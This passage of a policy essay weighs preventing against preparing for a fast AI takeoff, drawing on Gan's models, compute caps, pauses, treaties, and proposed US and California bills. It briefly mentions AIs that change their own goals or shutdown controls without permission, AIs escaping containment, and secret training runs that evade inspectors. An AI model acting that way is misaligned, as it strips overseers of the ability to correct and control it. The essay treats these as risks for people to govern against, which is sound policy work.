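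So someone who accepts that fast takeoffs carry most of the risk can respond in two ways. Preparation makes a fast takeoff safer if it happens, while prevention makes it less likely to happen. As before, let *f* be the chance of a fast takeoff, and *a* and *b* the risks of catastrophe in fast and slow ones. Suppose a year's effort has a chance *q* of slowing down a takeoff that would otherwise have been fast. It then lowers the total risk by *f* × *q* × (*a* − *b*). If the same effort spent on preparation would remove a fraction *t* of the risk in fast takeoffs, it would lower the total by *f* × *t* × *a*. Prevention is better when

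*q* / *t* > *a* / (*a* − *b*).

The chance of a fast takeoff cancels out of the comparison. If a fast takeoff is twice as dangerous as a slow one, *q* has to be more than twice *t* for prevention to be better, so a 1% chance of slowing the takeoff is worth as much as removing 0.5% of the risk in fast takeoffs. If a fast takeoff is ten times as dangerous, *q* only has to be slightly larger than *t*. But if the risk is 95% in a fast takeoff and 90% in a slow one, *q* has to be more than 19 times *t*, because a slow takeoff would probably end in catastrophe too. This helps explain why MIRI wants to halt AI development, not merely slow it down.

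Cotton-Barratt and Ord's example of a strategic choice was whether to build AI that resembles the brain. Safety researchers had argued against this because such an AI would be hard to understand and control. Cotton-Barratt and Ord suggested that it might be preferable anyway, because an AI that is hard to understand may also be worse at improving itself. This argument now looks weak, because today's neural networks speed up AI research even though they are very hard to understand. An AI can write training code for its successor without understanding its own workings.

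Cotton-Barratt and Ord also worried that warnings about recursive self-improvement would encourage people to try it. AI companies now talk openly about automating their research, though nobody can say how much the warnings contributed.

### Slowing the feedback loop

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* lists several possible restrictions, including speed limits, pauses and bans. They act on different parts of the loop in which AIs build better AIs.

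A government could limit the computing power that companies use for automated research. In the earlier growth model, with λ at 0.6 and β at 0.4, a company that uses a quarter as much computing power does research a little under half as fast. A thousandfold gain in efficiency then takes about 80 months instead of 35. But *r* is still 1.5, so each doubling takes only 87% as long as the one before. A fixed limit would slow progress but not stop it from accelerating, and regulators would have to keep tightening the limit to hold progress steady.

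Requiring people to do a tenth of the work would have a more lasting effect, because it would limit any speed-up to tenfold. But companies would have a strong incentive to turn that tenth into a formality.

A government could also lengthen the generation time by making companies wait before they use a new model to build the next one. If a company can build a model in a month but has to wait another three before using it for research, it can complete three generations a year instead of twelve. The AI Futures Project has suggested a similar rule that would let companies use only models at least nine months old for AI research.

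A cap on how fast AI improves would limit takeoff speed directly. In 2023, OpenAI's leaders suggested that companies could agree to a yearly limit on the rate of improvement in the most advanced AI. If the limit were one doubling of efficiency every six months, a thousandfold gain would take at least five years, whatever the value of *r*. But improvement would be hard to measure. Regulators would need a test that covers the abilities that matter, and companies might improve fastest at whatever the test leaves out.

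Pauses at set thresholds stop the loop until someone has checked that it is safe to continue. OpenAI's 2026 pause did this for two weeks. A pause gives auditors and safety researchers time, but the loop can run at least as fast afterwards unless another rule follows.

### Proposed bans and speed limits

MIRI has drafted a treaty that would stop the loop altogether, but no country has adopted it. Under the treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition that limits the size of training runs, tracks AI chips and bans research that brings superintelligence closer.

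*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) describes a more temporary agreement, the AI Futures Project's Plan A. The United States and China would agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence, pause in 2035 when AI reaches the level of top human experts, and restart in 2040. Inspectors would count chips, and companies could train models only in audited data centres. The timetable already looks late, since the AI Futures Project now thinks AI could well surpass top human experts before 2028.

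In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, which would ban superintelligence permanently and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency has written safety rules. The bill defines superintelligence to include AI that matches human abilities across a broad range of tasks, so AGI would also be illegal and a takeoff could not lawfully begin. People who broke the ban could face up to 20 years in prison. The bill would also commit the United States to seeking international agreements against superintelligence. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, judged it unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress.

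Representative Ro Khanna's proposal more directly targets the feedback loop. *'Civilizational extinction risk'* (Stan, 2026) reports that Khanna's Human Control Over AI Act would ban models that recursively improve themselves, or that change their own goals or shutdown controls without permission. The ban would last until federal safeguards exist and an agency approves the activity. At the end of September, Khanna had published only a summary and still planned to introduce the bill. Its effect would depend largely on how the final text separates self-improvement from assistance, since AI already writes most of the code at leading AI companies. Congress has passed neither proposal.

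California may act sooner. On 7 December 2026, State Senator Josh Becker introduced the Keeping Human Control of AI Act. According to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026), the bill would cap the share of computing power that the five fastest-moving companies devote to recursive self-improvement, and make them wait before using new models to train others. The state's emergency services office would adjust both limits every quarter, which addresses the problem of a fixed cap but would still be slow if the takeoff lasted only three months. Companies would also publish monthly reports on how they split computing power among safety, research and customers, and independent evaluators would check the reports (Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act*). KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI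 bills* (2026) describes a package of bills from the same day that includes a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI.

### What slowing down does to the risk

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) calculates how much a slower takeoff would help. The modeled takeoff starts when AI automates machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed it again lasts 18 months and carries a 75% risk of catastrophe. Each company puts half of its computing power into capability research, 5% into safety, and the rest into serving customers. Computing power doubles every six months, but a company needs four times as much to do research twice as fast.

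The table shows what happens if every company devotes the same smaller or larger share to capability research, with safety fixed at 5%.

| Share of computing power for capability research | Length of takeoff | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| 25% | 22 months | 66% |
| 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
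| 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Halving the research share adds only four months, because the company's computing power keeps growing in the meantime. To reach the lowest risk in the table, companies would have to almost stop capability research at first. By month 69 they would have about 2,900 times their initial computing power, so even 0.06% of it would exceed the amount they started with. That much growth is hard to believe, so the bottom rows are better as an illustration than as a forecast.

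Slowing down reduces the risk in this model because safety research removes about 8% of later danger each month, which outweighs the danger of living with the current AIs for another month. This rate is the parameter that can reverse the result. If safety research achieves nothing, a slower takeoff is more dangerous than a fast one.

Nobody has measured how productive safety research is in these terms. In a companion paper, Gan asks whether a regulator could promise both to keep the danger below about 1.6% per company per month and to delay progress by no more than a year. No rule can do both if safety research is less than 57% as productive as the model assumes. Anthropic's Dario Amodei argues that today's AI models have made safety research far more productive, but a regulator can't tell from his argument how productive it is.

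The result depends less on the pessimistic starting figure. When Gan lowers the assumed risk at full speed from 75% to 25%, the best common rule still cuts it to about 4%.

In Gan's model, companies don't slow down on their own because each of the three bears only part of the danger its speed creates, while arriving early improves its chance of leading the market. If one company cuts its research share to 0.06%, its rivals cut theirs only from 50% to 35%, and the risk falls to 57%. That reduction is about a quarter of what the same rule achieves when it binds all three. The White House accord of September 2026 sets safety controls but no limit on speed, so the model predicts it will not slow the race.

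### Unused computing power

Critics of a pause say companies would keep accumulating chips during it, which could make progress jump when the pause ends. They call this stock of chips a compute overhang. Gan's equations make it possible to estimate the size of the problem.

Suppose companies pause capability research for a year at the start of the takeoff and keep 5% of their computing power on safety. When they restart, they have four times as much computing power. If they put half of it into research again, the takeoff takes about 11 months instead of 18. So a pause meant to prevent a fast takeoff would cause one, at least if "fast" means under a year.

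The risk would still fall from 75% to about 52%, because people would have learned from an extra year of safety research. If the companies returned to their old pace by putting an eighth of their computing power into research instead of half, the risk would fall to 40%. The overhang therefore removes about a third of the pause's benefit, and a limit on research after the restart would preserve that third.

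Companies could also use the spare chips for safety. Gan considers a policy in which all computing power goes to safety research for a year. Companies then resume capability research at the old pace and keep the rest of their computing power on safety. The risk falls to 8%, even if safety research is only 69% as productive as assumed in the model. But the companies would serve no customers for 30 months, which any company or government would find very hard to accept.

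Another way to avoid an overhang is to limit the supply of chips as well as their use. One reader of an essay on takeoff strategy thought this might be easier than controlling software, because chip production relies on a fragile supply chain that spans several countries.

### Rivals and secret projects

If one country slows down alone, another may overtake it. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan models a follower six months behind the leader. If the leader stops, the follower needs 12 months to catch up, because at first it progresses mostly by copying the leader, and there is less to copy as the gap closes. A leading country therefore has more room to slow down than its lead suggests, but not enough for a pause of several years.

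A country that slows its own companies can raise the risk for the world. In Gan's model, a monthly cap on danger makes the leader safer but slows it most near the end of the takeoff. The follower can then catch up and develop equally dangerous systems with less safety knowledge.

If both countries pause, neither falls behind, but either could gain by continuing in secret. An agreement can last while each country has enough time to discover cheating and respond. That time shrinks as chips accumulate. After a two-year pause, a secret project could catch up in under six months instead of twelve. Plan A needs an agreement to hold for 60 months. With Gan's figures, a voluntary agreement holds for about 19 months, or about 32 if monitoring costs half as much, and can't get started if monitoring costs twice as much.

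These figures depend on guesses about what each country would gain from cheating, but they do show why better inspection technology would be valuable. They also show why a treaty should try to slow the growth of computing power, since the response time shrinks as the number of chips grows.

Better software also makes dangerous training runs much easier to hide from inspectors. Suppose such a run needs 100,000 chips today, and software efficiency doubles every six months. Two years later, the same run needs about 6,000, and inspectors who only look for very large data centres would miss it. This is one reason for MIRI to include restrictions on research in its draft treaty. Verifying that nobody is doing forbidden research would probably be much harder than counting chips.

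### Is it safer to arrive early?

Others see the overhang as a reason to build AGI sooner. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote in 2023 that many at the company thought the safest path was to reach AGI soon and then have a slow takeoff. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* reconstructs the case for this, though its writers don't fully accept it.

Some people argue that if companies build the best AI they can at each stage, they never accumulate a large stock of unused chips, so progress is smoother. Companies could also coordinate more easily while there are only a few of them, all Western and mostly willing to take the danger seriously. A month of safety research is worth more during the takeoff than before it, because researchers can study powerful AIs directly. Reaching AGI sooner could therefore make sense if the takeoff is longer as a result.

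One reader guessed that a six-month pause before the takeoff would shorten the takeoff by about three months. Another thought that time during the takeoff was ten times as valuable for alignment research as time before it. On those figures, the pause would gain six months of research time before the takeoff but lose the equivalent of thirty.

Other readers replied that companies can make AGI arrive sooner but can't choose a slow takeoff, since takeoff speed depends mostly on the technology. One of them still favoured going faster. He guessed that this would lower the chance of survival from 1% to 0% if alignment is hard and a fast takeoff is possible, but might raise it from 5% to 50% if overhangs matter a lot and alignment is only tricky. On those guesses, going faster would be clearly better unless the first case were far more likely, but that result depends almost entirely on the 50% figure.

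The case for early arrival looks weaker in 2026. Companies did move quickly, yet current forecasts predict a takeoff lasting between a few months and a year and a half. The original argument was mainly about hardware that companies might buy or invent later. But if AIs can do AI research, the chips already installed are an overhang too, because a company could switch them from serving customers to running automated researchers almost immediately. By building so many data centres, companies may have made a sudden acceleration easier.

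Coordination is also harder than it was in 2023. The AI Futures Project estimates that the leading country is only four to eight months ahead of its closest rival, so an agreement among Western companies would no longer be enough. But people inside the companies have become more willing to slow down. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including chief executives, signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to deliberately pace automated AI development.

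The strongest part of the early-arrival argument is that safety researchers learn more from powerful AIs than from weak ones. Now that such AIs exist, this is a reason to pause during the takeoff, when researchers have the best systems to study. The pause shouldn't come too late in the takeoff, though, because most of the danger in Gan's model comes near its end.

### What people can prepare

Chan and colleagues want governments to prepare before an intelligence explosion begins, because it would move faster than ordinary policymaking. Their most urgent proposal is to find out what is happening inside AI companies. Companies would report how much of their research is done by AIs, how quickly their algorithms are improving, and how they divide spending among people, experiments and AI labour. These figures would help outsiders estimate *r* and notice when an explosion was starting. Companies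 would also report incidents and explain how they decide to give AIs more responsibility in research. Governments could station auditors inside the companies, as the US nuclear regulator stations inspectors at power plants.

A bipartisan bill covers a small part of this. According to a press release from Rep. George Whitesides' office, *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI*, a federal testing centre would track how well AIs can do AI research on their own. The centre could ask companies, under its testing agreements with them, how much of this work is done without human review. The bill would not limit the speed of research.

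Chan and colleagues also recommend emergency plans for a loss of control, an international crisis or sudden mass unemployment, and war games to test how governments would react. Data centre operators could work out in advance how to pause particular research projects without shutting everything down. Such plans are most useful if they include clear triggers. For example, a law could require an audit to begin within a week if a company's progress reached three times its earlier pace, and require the company to suspend automated research at five times. During a takeoff, officials would then have to confirm a measurement rather than start debating what to do.

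Emergency powers have risks of their own. Chan and colleagues warn that a government might use badly designed rules to slow every company except a favourite. This could concentrate power in the way people fear a fast takeoff would.

Safety researchers can prepare for a fast takeoff by choosing good questions for AIs to work on and developing reliable ways to check the answers. When companies in Gan's model move all of their computing power into safety, they use 20 times as much on it but learn only 2.7 times as fast. Preparation might let people get more from those AIs, and it would be useful in a three-month takeoff or during a one-year pause.

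Some decisions can't wait for superintelligent advisers, even trustworthy ones. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue against solving only alignment and leaving every other problem to AI. New weapons might arrive before AIs that can defend against them. A small group might seize power first and then decide what the AIs work on. Countries may also agree more readily to share power while none of them knows which will end up strongest.

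MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the past century's progress compressed into a decade. The Cuban missile crisis would last 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have about 20 minutes to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert later wrote that if they had had to decide within 24 hours, they would probably have taken a much riskier course. Superintelligent advisers might help with such decisions, but human brains and official schedules would still slow them down. For example, US regulators held a key meeting on the first Covid vaccine almost a month after the trial results, partly because they had to give at least 15 days' notice.

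MacAskill and Moorhouse want people to start now on reforms that take years. These include spreading data centres across democratic countries, making it easier for governments to use AI, and working out laws for digital minds and for property in space. Most of these would help at any takeoff speed, but there may be little time for them if a takeoff starts in 2027.

### Shared measures and conflicts

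Reporting helps with both prevention and preparation, because a government must know that automated research is happening before it can slow it or respond to it. Chip tracking and the power to pause a data centre also serve both aims, since they can enforce a speed limit agreed beforehand or help contain an AI that has escaped. These measures are a good place to begin if people don't know which approach will succeed.

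Prevention also makes preparation more valuable by giving people time to finish it. But preparation can make prevention less effective, because companies may respond to better safety by going faster. In Gan's model, if safety research becomes 25% more productive, the risk at the old pace falls from 75% to 63%. The companies then put 61% of their computing power into capability research instead of 50%, which raises the risk to 66%. A common speed limit would prevent that increase.

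A ban on automated AI research would conflict more directly with preparation. AIs that can improve alignment methods can often improve capabilities too, so a strict ban would deprive safety researchers of their most productive assistants. An exemption for safety research would keep that help, but companies could relabel other research as safety research. Regulators would need to check what the AIs were working on as well as how much computing power they used.

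Preventing a fast takeoff and preparing for one can also conflict over who should have advanced AI. A pause is easier to agree on and verify if a few companies in a few countries control the chips. MacAskill and Moorhouse want to spread data centres and access more widely so that no small group can seize power. That would be a useful protection if a fast takeoff happened anyway, but inspectors verifying a pause would have more places to search.

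The choice also depends on who is making it. A legislator who can help pass a binding speed limit may be more likely to change the takeoff than to solve a technical problem. Most safety researchers have little influence over such laws but can improve the methods that companies will use. For them, *q* may be close to zero while *t* is small but positive, so preparation can be the better use of their time even if prevention would do more good for the world.
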